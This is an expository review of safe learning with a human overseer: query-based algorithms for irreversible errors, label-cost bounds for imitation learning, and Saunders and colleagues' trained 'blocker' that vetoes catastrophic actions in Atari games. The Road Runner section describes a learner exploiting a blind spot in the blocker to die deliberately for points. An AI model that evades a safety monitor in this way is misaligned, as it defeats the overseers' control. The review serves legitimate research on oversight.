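In step 2, the learner compares the current state only with states where the overseer took the action it is about to take. Suppose a car is about to coast. If the overseer braked in an almost identical scene and has coasted only in very different ones, the learner treats coasting as unfamiliar and asks the overseer. It acts by itself only if the overseer took the same action in a state within ε of the current one, so by local generalization a wrong action adds at most Lε to the risk.

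The random checks in step 5 do not offer this protection, because in a familiar state the learner takes its provisional action regardless of the overseer's answer. The answer can therefore prevent later mistakes but not the current one.

### From prediction to survival to reward

The 2025 paper proves its guarantee by solving an easy problem and then converting that solution into solutions for harder ones. In the easy problem, the learner predicts the overseer's actions, mistakes do no harm, and the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. For a class with Littlestone dimension d, some learner makes at most d mistakes in this setting.

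A learner that receives answers on only some steps makes more mistakes because many go uncorrected. Plaut and colleagues show that if the learner checks an average of k out of T steps, chosen at random, the limit on its expected number of mistakes rises by a factor of at most T/k. For example, if the limit is ten mistakes with constant correction, checking one step in ten raises it to at most 100. The argument works with any algorithm for the easy problem that has a suitable guarantee.

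If mistakes can be catastrophic, the learner also asks in unfamiliar states. It is expected to make at most R mistakes, each of which adds at most Lε to the risk, so its chance of survival is at most LεR lower than the overseer's. If R is 100, L is 1 and ε is 0.0001, the difference is at most 0.01.

A learner can survive in one particular environment without earning reward, just as a parked car avoids crashes but takes nobody anywhere. But the learner never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the limit on added risk must hold for every payoff rule that satisfies local generalization. Such a rule can encode the chance of moving into any given set of states. A learner that stays within the limit under all these rules must therefore reach nearly the same states as the overseer and earn nearly the same reward.

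The proof splits the regret into two parts. One is the reward lost by acting differently from the overseer in the states the learner visits. The other is the reward lost because those states are worse than the ones the overseer would have reached. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the total added risk, where T is the number of steps, so a total added risk of 0.01 over a million steps limits the regret to about 10,000 units, or 0.01 per step.

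This guarantee covers a single run without resets, even if there are infinitely many states and some are impossible to leave. The 2024 paper left the existence of such an algorithm as an open problem. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier result that gives both sublinear regret and sublinear queries under these conditions.

The guarantee also requires the overseer's policy to belong to a known class. If the policy might fall outside that class, the usual limit on mistakes is of order √T instead of d. The threshold ε would then have to fall faster than 1/√T to keep the total risk near zero. In a space of two or more dimensions, covering the states at spacing ε would take more than T queries.

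### What a stricter threshold costs

The queries come from three sources: the k random checks, at most R queries in unfamiliar states where the provisional action was wrong, and queries in unfamiliar states where it was right. Geometry limits the last group because each of these queries stores a state more than ε from every stored state with the same action. On a line of length 1, with ε equal to 0.001, only about 1,000 points can be that far apart. In a cube with sides of length 1, the number is on the order of a billion. In general, the limit is proportional to the number of actions times (D/ε)^n, where D is the greatest distance between two visited states and n is the number of dimensions.

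Halving ε halves the possible damage from each wrong action. But it multiplies the limit on this last group of queries by 2 in one dimension, 8 in three, and 1,024 in ten.

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The expected number of queries is then at most of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + D^n),

where d is the VC dimension and D^n stands for its average over runs. For a finite Littlestone dimension without smoothness, d is that dimension and the term 1/σ disappears. The table gives the power of T alone for a million steps. The 2024 algorithm had a larger exponent, (4n+1)/(4n+2).

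| Dimensions | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm | 2025 analysis with the 2024 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 178,000 | 139,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 518,000 |

The later algorithm has a weaker safety guarantee than the 2024 algorithm. In one dimension, the 2024 algorithm treats a state as familiar only if it is within 0.0001 of a stored one, while the later algorithm allows a distance of 0.001. Leaving aside the other factors, the limit on added risk is 0.01 for the 2024 algorithm and 0.03 for the later one. For a fairer comparison, the last column of the table applies the later paper's general bound with the stricter threshold and a suitable number of random checks. This gives the same limit on added risk as in 2024, again leaving aside the other factors, and the number of queries in one dimension falls by a factor of ten.

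This saving comes from a better analysis of the random checks. In the 2024 proof, the limit on mistakes grows with the inverse square of the share of steps checked, so checking one step in ten instead of every step multiplies the limit by 100. In the later proof, it grows only with the inverse, so the same change multiplies it by 10. The exponent in the last column is also smaller than the published bound's exponent, 2n/(2n+1), so the method needs fewer queries than the published number. The gain almost disappears in ten dimensions.

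All these figures leave out factors that can be large. Even if d, σ and D are all 1, the bracket in the formula equals 3, and the bound on queries in ten dimensions exceeds the run's million steps. The limit on added risk is also weak for a run of this length. In one dimension, with L, d and σ equal to 1, it is about 0.47 for a million steps if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, and it falls below 0.01 only after about 10^14 steps. These are upper limits, so a real learner might do far better, but they guarantee little about a run of ordinary length.

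### Steep danger and varied states

One measure of danger is the constant L, which describes how steeply the risk changes from one state to the next. L multiplies the limit on damage, so doubling L doubles that limit. It does not appear in the limit on queries, because the learner does not know L and asks just as often whatever its value.

When danger is steeper, a designer needs more queries to keep the damage constant. The designer can halve ε, which multiplies the limit on queries in unfamiliar states by 2^n, or double the number of random checks, which halves the limit on mistakes. In three dimensions, doubling the checks adds far fewer queries than multiplying the other queries by eight. In ten dimensions, the learner already checks on more than half the steps in a million-step run, so it cannot double its checks.

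The variety of states also affects the number of queries. If a delivery robot moves from one building to a district twice as long in every dimension of its state space, D doubles and D^n grows by a factor of 2^n. The number of dimensions matters most, because it determines how slowly the rate of queries falls. Considering only the power of T, the rate falls to one query in ten steps after 10,000 steps in one dimension, 100 million in three, and 10^22 in ten, which at one step per second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

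This dependence on dimension does not come from catastrophes as such. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinitely many states and recoverable errors, has the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2). A learner that explores by trial and error also has to cover the space of states, which the overseer has to do for it when errors are permanent.

### Recognising an unfamiliar state

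The algorithm needs perfect measurements of the distances between states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. But they argue that the learner doesn't need information about how the states are encoded, as long as it receives the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant stored one.

The detector can make two kinds of error, with very different consequences. If it treats a familiar state as new, the learner wastes a query. If it treats a new state as familiar, the learner may take an action that the overseer has never taken in any nearby state, and the limit of Lε no longer applies. Reducing ε does not help if the measured distances are wrong. Suppose a run contains 10,000 unfamiliar states, the detector misses 1% of them, and the provisional action is wrong in half of those. The learner then takes 50 wrong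 actions, with no limit on the harm from each.

Whether local generalization holds depends on which features the distance includes. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an encoding that recorded only the width would place two very different cases close together, and a better encoding would have to separate them.

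The robot arm that is weaker in the cold has the same problem. If the state includes only the weight of the load, the distance between a warm morning and a cold one is zero. Adding temperature solves this but also adds a dimension. A designer therefore has to choose between an encoding with few features, which may hide a danger, and one with many, which requires more queries. With 1,000 separate features in the distance, the power of T alone would come to about 993,000 queries in a million steps.

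Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded data, so that the overseer doesn't have to cover the whole space by answering queries. They expect this to improve the bounds significantly but do not prove it. Recordings would help most where they already exist, as with years of ordinary driving. If the overseer has to make new ones, they do part of the work before the run instead of during it. As with behaviour cloning, the recordings would also miss many of the states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes, so it would still have to query the overseer there.

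The algorithm also faces a computational obstacle, because its list of policies must closely approximate the whole class. Under a standard bound used in the 2024 paper, a class of VC dimension 10 could need about 10^76 policies for a run of a million steps. The proof also assumes that the learner observes the complete state. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Trial runs instead of answers

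An overseer can also help by showing the learner what would happen, without saying what to do. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner specifies a policy and asks for a rollout, or trial run, of it. For a large class of environments with inescapable states, regret grows no faster than √T, and the rollouts contain on the order of log T steps in total. When T is a million, log T is about 14, compared with the 32,000 queries in the table for one dimension.

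These numbers are not directly comparable. The method needs a finite number of states, so with enough time the learner could ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues also note that its bounds include a term for roughly how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, this term makes both the regret and the number of trial steps grow in proportion to T. Their own bounds hold even when actions are as bad as possible.

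Rollouts also provide a different kind of help from an overseer's advice. They suit tasks with a reliable simulator or a disposable copy of the system, and they do not require an overseer who knows the right action. In surgery, a supervisor can say where to cut but cannot try out the learner's plan on a patient and then undo it.

More recent research explores learning without an overseer. At a 2026 conference, Sarah Liaw and Plaut presented an abstaining learner that learns from errors that are bad but not catastrophic. It divides the region around its familiar inputs into small cells and acts in each cell until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. It always abstains outside the region. The size of the region grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

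Liaw and Plaut also prove that this caution is necessary. If inputs can be extremely unusual, a learner that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret, because a single action can do unlimited harm. However, their bound is weak over short runs. Its main term is T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), or about 1.9 million for a million steps in one dimension, ignoring constants. A learner that always abstained would lose at most a million, since acting never earns more than 1 per step.

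SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), relies on policies that exist before learning begins. It satisfies a safety constraint throughout learning, and its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The guarantee requires a model of the environment with correct uncertainty estimates, so harm is still possible if the model's predictions miss a danger and its estimated uncertainty is low. The guarantee covers learning in episodes, not a single continuous run.

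## How label prices and overseer mistakes affect the count when tasks can restart

When a task restarts after every episode, the learner loses at most one episode's reward by crashing. It can therefore make mistakes during training, and the overseer's job is to teach it rather than protect it. Research in this setting is mostly about how many of the overseer's actions the learner must see as labels before its final policy earns almost as much as the overseer's. That number depends on how much each label costs and how reliable the labels are.

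### Compounding error

Suppose a robot walks along a path for 1,000 steps and earns 1 unit of reward for each step it spends on the path. It learned by behaviour cloning from an overseer who never left the path, so the recordings don't show how to climb out of a ditch. At each step on the path, the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stepping into a ditch, where it stays until the reset. It loses about 48 units per episode on average. If it could get back to the path one step later, it would lose only 0.1. In an episode twice as long, the robot loses about 187 units if it can't climb out, almost four times as much as before, but only 0.2 if it can. Researchers call this rapid growth compounding error.

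When a task can restart, a half-trained robot can be allowed to fall into a ditch so that the overseer can label the states there, as in DAgger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes another option, generative adversarial imitation learning, which needs only the initial recordings. It replaces further queries with extensive trial and error, which can be risky on physical systems.

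### Counting whole recordings

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the difference between the number of recordings needed by behaviour cloning and by interactive methods is usually much smaller than theorists had long believed. The earlier view was that behaviour cloning needs a number proportional to H², while interactive methods need only a number proportional to H if the overseer can recover from mistakes. The paper's main result covers an overseer who always takes the same action in the same situation and whose policy is one of B candidates.

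The analysis considers how often a candidate departs from the overseer at any point in an episode. Suppose a bad candidate departs in 1% of episodes. The chance that 1,390 recordings include none of these episodes is 0.99^1,390, or about one in 1.2 million. With 2^20 candidates (about a million), roughly one bad candidate might match every recording by luck. With 1,850 recordings, the chance that any does is below 1%. Until its first departure, the learner goes through the same states as the overseer, so it also departs in 1% of its own episodes. If R is the highest total reward in an episode, an episode with a departure loses at most R. With R = 1,000, the final policy's regret is therefore at most 10 per episode.

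In general, the regret after n recordings is at most of the order of

R × ln B / n.

The full theorem has a constant of 8 and a term for the confidence level. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals H, so the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to H, not H².

The older proof's bound is looser by a factor of H because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. In one, all the learner's errors fall in a few episodes, which the recordings can easily miss. In the other, the errors are spread over many episodes, and each ruins an episode that would otherwise have gone well.

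Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction cannot improve on this result in general. For example, a delivery robot might start each episode in one of two buildings and stay there. If the second building comes up once in n episodes on average, there is about a 37% chance that none of n recordings shows it. The robot then has to guess how to behave in that building, and if it guesses wrong, it loses reward at every step. Queries during the robot's own episodes don't help, because the robot can't reach the second building more often. This holds even though the overseer could recover from any single wrong action with a loss of 1 in reward.

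The experiments support the theory when its assumptions hold. On a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider, longer episodes did not significantly increase regret when the researchers kept the overseer's total reward constant. Regret did rise with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because the learner has to learn a more complex policy for longer sequences.

### When interaction still helps

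This result depends on the learner using the same policy, or at least the same parameters, at every step. If it learns a separate policy for each step, ln B is about H times larger, and the recordings needed for behaviour cloning again grow as H². DAgger can then do better if mistakes are easy to correct. But Foster and colleagues point out that almost all practical systems share parameters across steps.

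The overseer's policy must also be among the candidates. If even the best candidate errs at a rate of 0.0001 per step on the overseer's states, behaviour cloning may lose up to 100 units per episode when H and R are both 1,000, however many recordings it has. Interaction can help in some such cases. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the overseer's first action is random and very hard to imitate, but the overseer can easily correct a bad first action at the second step. A learner that queries the overseer needs to learn only the correction.

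Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, develop this idea further. An overseer may choose between two equally good routes for reasons that the learner cannot model. The learner doesn't need to predict the choice if it can estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that would follow if the overseer took over afterwards. The paper's algorithm, OVI, queries the overseer in states that the learner reaches, and requires only that the learner's candidate value functions include the overseer's. Viano and colleagues prove that recordings alone cannot provide the same benefit. The limit on queries grows as the fifth power of the horizon, so it offers little practical guidance. In experiments, OVI outperformed both behaviour cloning and DAgger, by the most when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the overseer's.

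An overseer can also have information that the learner lacks. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compares several programs as overseers on a planning problem with an uncertain future. DAgger helped substantially mainly when the overseer knew what would happen. With overseers that did not know the future, it did only slightly better than learning from recordings, and additional queries helped less and less.

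### Counting labelled states

Foster and colleagues count whole recordings, and an interactive method in their comparison also receives labels for an entire episode. An overseer could answer about a single state instead. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, show that interaction can have a large advantage if each labelled state has its own price. Their comparison uses two further quantities:

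- The recovery cost μ is the quantity u from Ross and colleagues' bound for DAgger, the most that one wrong action can cost if the overseer then takes over.
- The price ratio C is the cost of one answer to a query divided by the cost of one state in a recording. It is at least 1, because an overseer who answers a query must first understand a situation that somebody else created.

Their algorithm, STAGGER, works as follows:

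1. The learner runs its current policy for an episode.
2. It picks one state from the episode at random and asks what the overseer would have done there.
3. It reduces the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer, and starts the next episode.

The final policy picks one of the intermediate policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. After N queries, these policies disagree with the overseer in a share of at most about ln B/N of the states they visit. An episode has H states, and each wrong action costs at most μ, so the regret is at most

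μ × H × ln B / N,

apart from a term for the confidence level. For the price of N answers, a designer could buy CN/H recordings, with which the regret of behaviour cloning is at most of the order of R × H × ln B / (CN). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ.

Suppose H and R are 1,000, μ is 1, there are 2^20 candidates, and the target regret is 10 per episode. Ignoring constants and confidence terms, STAGGER needs about 1,390 labelled states. Behaviour cloning needs about 1,390 recordings of 1,000 states each, or 1.39 million labelled states. If the overseer records one state per second, the recordings take 385 hours. The table shows how STAGGER compares with behaviour cloning if each answer takes 30 seconds (C = 30).

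| Recovery cost μ | Queries for STAGGER | Overseer's time at 30 seconds per answer | Price ratio at which the methods cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,390 | 12 hours | 1,000 |
| 10 | 13,900 | 116 hours | 100 |
| 100 | 139,000 | 1,160 hours | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.39 million | 11,600 hours | 1 |

In the last row, one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, as in Heaven or Hell, so interaction has no advantage at any label price.

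Keeping only one state from each recording would not give behaviour cloning the same saving. With N separate states, its error rate on the overseer's states could fall to about ln B/N. But one error might lead to a ditch that no recording shows, with a loss of up to R instead of μ, so the guarantee would still require 1.39 million labels. STAGGER needs fewer because it collects labels for states the learner reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.

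In this example, STAGGER and behaviour cloning each use about 1,390 episodes, but the overseer acts in every episode under behaviour cloning, while the half-trained learner acts in every episode under STAGGER. As in DAgger, the overseer's answers come too late to prevent harm. Li and Zhang assume that running the learner costs nothing, which is reasonable in a simulator. On a real robot, the designer would have to add the cost of crashes and of resetting the robot after each one.

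Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a trained neural network as the overseer. When an answer cost the same as a recorded state, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than behaviour cloning, especially on the harder tasks. With half as many labels, it matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks. Li and Zhang suggest that on one task, Walker, STAGGER would still be worthwhile if an answer cost three times as much as a recorded state. These savings are much smaller than the factor of 1,000 in the example. One reason may be that the example assumes the worst case for behaviour cloning, whereas its performance on tasks like these depends little on episode length.

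Spreading the queries over many episodes also matters. Li and Zhang tested a version that asks the overseer to label every state in an episode. In theory it matches behaviour cloning per recording, whatever the recovery cost. But on the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, it needed many more labels than STAGGER. Early in training, the learner performs badly for most of an episode, so the overseer has to label hundreds of states that a better policy would never visit. The difference was smaller on the other two robots, because their episodes end when the robot falls.

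### Starting with recordings

A learner that starts with no recordings may fail so early that it never reaches the states it most needs to ask about. Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER first discards every candidate that contradicts a set of recordings, then queries the overseer as in STAGGER. Its regret is at most on the order of the smaller of two limits, one for the recordings and one for the queries. The limit for the recordings can be up to H times larger than the limit for ordinary behaviour cloning, though Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this factor.

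A walk along a cliff illustrates the advantage. A learner that takes a wrong step at the edge falls and makes no more progress until the reset. The overseer usually stays on the edge and occasionally moves to a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner that doesn't know the way out stays for the rest of the episode.

Behaviour cloning's recordings never include the rest area, because the overseer never goes there. It can avoid getting stuck only by learning the right action in nearly every state on the slope, and most of those states rarely appear in the recordings. STAGGER would learn the way out from one answer, but its early policies keep falling off the cliff before they reach the rest area. WARM-STAGGER learns what to do at the edge from the recordings and how to leave the rest area from a query. With S states in total, it matches the overseer at a labelling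 cost of about S + C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Behaviour cloning can still perform badly at a cost on the order of H × S, and STAGGER at a cost on the order of C × H × S.

Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 states on the edge, 1,000 on the slope and episodes of 100 steps. By their formula, 18 recordings are enough to include all 200 edge states with 95% probability. With only two recordings' worth of data, WARM-STAGGER still had to explore the edge by falling off it. With eight recordings' worth, it needed significantly fewer labels in total than either other method. Behaviour cloning still performed poorly after its recordings covered 80% of the slope.

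On the four simulated robots, WARM-STAGGER did better than both alternatives when an answer cost twice as much as a recorded state, provided it started with a suitable number of recordings. But the budgets were small. For two of the robots, the total was 400 labels, which behaviour cloning received as consecutive states covering less than half of one full episode. Some of WARM-STAGGER's advantage may therefore come from seeing more varied states.

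### Overseers who answer at random

So far, the overseer has always given the same answer in the same situation, but Foster and colleagues also consider an overseer whose actions are partly random. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows as R² × ln B divided by the square of the target regret, which in the earlier example is about 139,000 recordings instead of 1,390. Interaction cannot, in general, reduce this number. If no single action changes the expected remaining reward by more than 1, the number falls back to roughly its earlier level, because the random choices make little difference.

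Here the learner only has to do as well as the overseer, random errors included. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) sets a higher standard, requiring the learner to match a policy that always takes the overseer's most likely action. For example, if an overseer correctly brakes 60% of the time and mistakenly coasts 40% of the time, the learner should always brake.

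When an overseer makes mistakes, the number of answers a learner needs depends on the margin, which is the probability of the overseer's most likely action minus that of the next most likely one. With two options, an overseer who is right 90% of the time has a margin of 0.8, and one who is right 60% of the time has a margin of 0.2. Suppose the learner can ask repeatedly about a single state, and the errors are independent. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), 15 answers are enough for the majority to be right with 99% probability if the margin is 0.8, and 231 are enough if it is 0.2. This number grows as the inverse square of the margin, so a quarter of the margin takes about 16 times as many answers.

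Recordings from a random overseer can be almost useless for this purpose. Sekhari and colleagues prove this with a branching path on which the learner must turn left or right at each of H junctions. Only one sequence of turns leads to the best destination, and the overseer makes the correct turn 75% of the time. The overseer completes the whole sequence with probability 0.75^H, or about 1 in 1.8 million for 50 junctions, so the recordings contain very little information about the last junctions on the correct route. They state that the number of recordings needed is on the order of 2^H, but their proof supports only about (4/3)^H, which is still exponential.

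A learner that can ask questions avoids this problem by taking a majority vote of the overseer's answers at the first junction, walking to the next one itself, and asking again there. With 69 answers at each of the 50 junctions, or 3,450 in total, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the learner gets the whole route right with 99% probability. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result, because a learner that only has to match the overseer's average reward doesn't need to find the best destination when the overseer almost never reaches it.

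### Asking only when the answer could change

Asking 69 times at every junction would be wasteful if some answers also apply at other junctions. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, RAVIOLI, estimates the probability of each of the overseer's actions in every state. It then considers all the other estimates that fit the past answers about equally well. If the same action is most likely under all of them, the learner doesn't ask.

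For example, suppose the learner estimates that the overseer would brake with probability 0.7 and coast with probability 0.3, a margin of 0.4. If the plausible candidates' margins differ from this by at most 0.3, braking is more likely under all of them, so the learner does not ask. If they differ by up to 0.5, coasting might be more likely under at least one, so the learner asks. As in STAGGER, the learner acts on its own estimate whether or not it asks.

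The number of queries depends on how often a new state can be surprising, which is measured by the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, for each state, some candidate almost agrees with the truth on all the earlier states but differs clearly on that state. If each candidate is a weighted sum of d features, the eluder dimension is roughly proportional to d. For a finite class, it can be as large as the number of candidates minus one, as in the earlier case of a single dangerous situation among many.

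Let E be the eluder dimension and B the number of candidates for each step. For any threshold ε, let M be the number of steps, over all episodes, at which a policy that always took the overseer's most likely action would be in a state with a margin of ε or less. The number of queries is then at most of the order of

H × M + (H² / ε²) × ln B × E,

ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The designer doesn't have to choose ε, because the limit holds for whichever value makes it smallest.

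Suppose H is 10, B is 2^20, E is 10, and M is zero. The limit is then about 21,700 queries for an overseer who is right 90% of the time in every state, and about 347,000, or 16 times as many, for one who is right 60% of the time. A matching lower bound for single-step tasks shows that the dependence on the inverse square of the margin is unavoidable, and that some measure like the eluder dimension is necessary in the worst case.

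The term H × M can keep growing as long as the learner runs. If one episode in a hundred includes a state where the overseer is equally likely to choose either action, and H is 100, this term allows an average of one query per episode forever. The choice in such a state may be difficult, or both actions may be equally good. The overseer's answers look the same in both cases, so the learner may make many queries about choices that don't matter.

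M does not include difficult states that only the learner visits. This matters because a human driver may be sure what to do in ordinary traffic but not in an emergency the learner has caused. The proof can ignore those states because the learner's first departure from the better policy must happen in a state the better policy would also visit. But it then assumes that the departure could ruin the whole episode, so an overseer who can recover easily does not reduce the limit.

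Sekhari and colleagues tested a practical version on cartpole, a simulation in which the learner moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The learner improved somewhat more slowly than with DAgger, which asks at every step, but made far fewer queries. This test is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because the single overseer was reliable everywhere a good policy would take the cart. Other tests used two, three or five overseers, each reliable on only part of the track and answering at random elsewhere. None of them could balance the pole well alone. By following whichever overseer seemed most confident in each state, the learner got better results than any of them and needed fewer queries than a version that always asked.

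The full algorithm is impractical for large neural networks because the learner would have to search through all plausible candidates before each decision. The experiments used an approximate search and a network with only four hidden units.

### Random errors and shared blind spots

These guarantees require the overseer's advice to be predictable in some way, but not necessarily good. They measure the learner against whatever the overseer does or prefers.

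| Guarantee | What it assumes about the overseer | What the learner has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (Foster and colleagues) | The policy is among the candidates, and is either consistent or random with fixed probabilities | The overseer's average reward |
| STAGGER and WARM-STAGGER (Li and Zhang) | The policy is consistent and among the candidates; for STAGGER's advantage, the overseer can also recover cheaply from a wrong action | The overseer's average reward |
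| OVI (Viano and colleagues) | The value function is among the candidates | The overseer's average reward |
| RAVIOLI (Sekhari and colleagues) | Answers vary at random with fixed probabilities that one of the candidates describes; few queries are enough only if most margins are large | A policy that always takes the overseer's most likely action |

Asking the same question repeatedly corrects only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Errors from momentary inattention may be close to random, and so may some labelling errors like those in Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner data. But a blind spot tends to produce the same error each time. Suppose an overseer who has never driven on ice recommends hard braking on an icy bend nine times out of ten, when the right action is to steer gently. The margin is 0.8, so the learner soon becomes confident in the wrong action and stops asking,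 and more answers would only make it more confident. Sekhari and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their learner has to match may not be the best one for the task.

Even random errors may not average out if the learner asks the same person the same question repeatedly. Someone who misreads a camera image once is likely to misread it again, so 15 answers about that image may contain little more information than one. The calculations above assume that errors in repeated answers are independent.

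Additional overseers help only if their errors differ. If three overseers are each independently wrong in 10% of states, the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If all three learned from the same manual and are wrong in the same states, the majority is still wrong in 10%. Following the most confident overseer, as in the cartpole tests, could make matters worse, because an overseer can make the same mistake very consistently. As *Physical AI* points out, adding corrections to the training data helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

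The learner needs evidence beyond the overseer's answers to discover a blind spot. The imitation methods in this section do not use rewards, so a learner using them learns nothing from a crash after following the overseer's advice. Li and Zhang note that combining imitation with reinforcement learning may be preferable when overseers make mistakes. If the task restarts, a learner that observes rewards could discover the bad advice about icy bends after losing a few episodes. In a single run with permanent errors, it might discover the problem only after a catastrophe.

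## Experiments with blockers trained on human vetoes

When an agent has only one run and its errors are permanent, someone has to stop a fatal action before it takes effect, but nobody can watch the agent for tens of millions of steps. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried training a program on a person's vetoes so that it could take over the vetoing, a scheme they called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). Their experiment measured how much human time this takes and showed several ways it can fail.

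### Handing over from a person to a program

HIRL works as follows:

1. An untrained learner starts playing a game, slowed down so that a person can check every action it proposes. If an action would cause a catastrophe, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the learner receives a penalty in place of its reward. The system records each state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
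2. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and train the blocker. This is a neural network that predicts, from the screen image and the proposed action, whether the person would have blocked it. They check its predictions on records that they kept out of the training data.
3. The blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The person's work then ends, but the blocker goes on checking every action for as long as the learner runs.

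The blocker scores each action between 0 and 1, and the researchers choose the threshold above which it blocks. A low threshold catches more catastrophes but also stops more safe actions, and if it stops too many, the learner cannot learn the game. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it until learning becomes possible. Most of the blocker's errors are then needless blocks, which do little harm. But a low threshold helps only with catastrophes that score higher than most safe actions. If a fatal action scores 0.01 and most safe actions score 0.05, any threshold that stops the fatal action also stops most safe ones.

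### Three games

Nothing that happens in an Atari game does real harm, so the researchers stipulated a catastrophe for each game.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result under the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
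| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | Another action of the learner's choice | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocker did not seem to slow learning, and the learner played well in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner the learner still died with the blocker, but the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

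The Pong blocker also worked for learners that had played no part in its training. It stopped every catastrophe by learners with other network designs, by one that used a different learning algorithm, and by one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A designer trying several learners on the same task may therefore need to run the human phase only once.

### Why a penalty was not enough

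Saunders and colleagues also tested a learner that received penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the best total score any learner had achieved, so that no points gained through a catastrophe could outweigh it. The learner caused far fewer catastrophes than one without penalties, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

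To find out why, they counted how often the HIRL learner still attempted catastrophes after it had mastered Pong. They varied whether it was still training and whether it chose its actions partly at random.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still training | Training switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Actions partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choices while training continued made attempts more frequent, so random choices were not the main cause. Attempts fell only when training stopped. Saunders and colleagues attribute the continued attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old lesson as it adjusts to new data. Once the learner avoids the forbidden zone, it gathers no new examples of what happens there. Later updates gradually overwrite the lesson, and the learner tries the zone again. Even after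 it had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

The blocker's training has ended, so it doesn't forget in this way. A designer could also stop training the learner, but then the learner could no longer improve or adapt. As long as the learner keeps training, a good safety record is no reason to remove the blocker.

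### How a learner got past the blocker

In Road Runner, a player can sometimes score more points by dying. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of level 1, where an unskilled player earns more points than on level 2. Learners often discover this trick, so they have an incentive to find any kind of death that the blocker doesn't recognise.

An early version of the Road Runner blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames, apart from a few brief spikes. Then the learner began running along the top of the screen to the top right corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose to 0.002 per frame. Saunders and colleagues think the blocker failed because the screen looks different when the player is in that position.

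The researchers looked for labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data and spent 20 minutes correcting them. After retraining, the death rate fell from 2,000 to 100 per million frames. But they knew to check the labels only because the learner had died so often, and if it had been driving on a real road, even one death would have been too many.

### How much human time a blocker takes

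A person in the human phase has to check every observation, most of which are safe. The total time is therefore the time per label multiplied by the number of observations. That number is in turn the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples, multiplied by the number of observations the person gets through for each one:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

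For Pong, this comes to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The learner attempted a catastrophe as often as once in 166 observations only because it was untrained. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, and it attempted one in about 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with a learner at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour working days.

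Training a blocker can thus take about 600 times as much human time when the learner is safer, because the blocker needs a certain number of examples of bad actions and a careful learner rarely produces them. The paper also suggests starting with a policy that imitates a person. Such a policy would cause fewer accidents at first, but the overseer would have to watch for much longer to collect enough vetoes. The designer would still need the blocker, because the policy may fail in new situations and further training may make it less careful.

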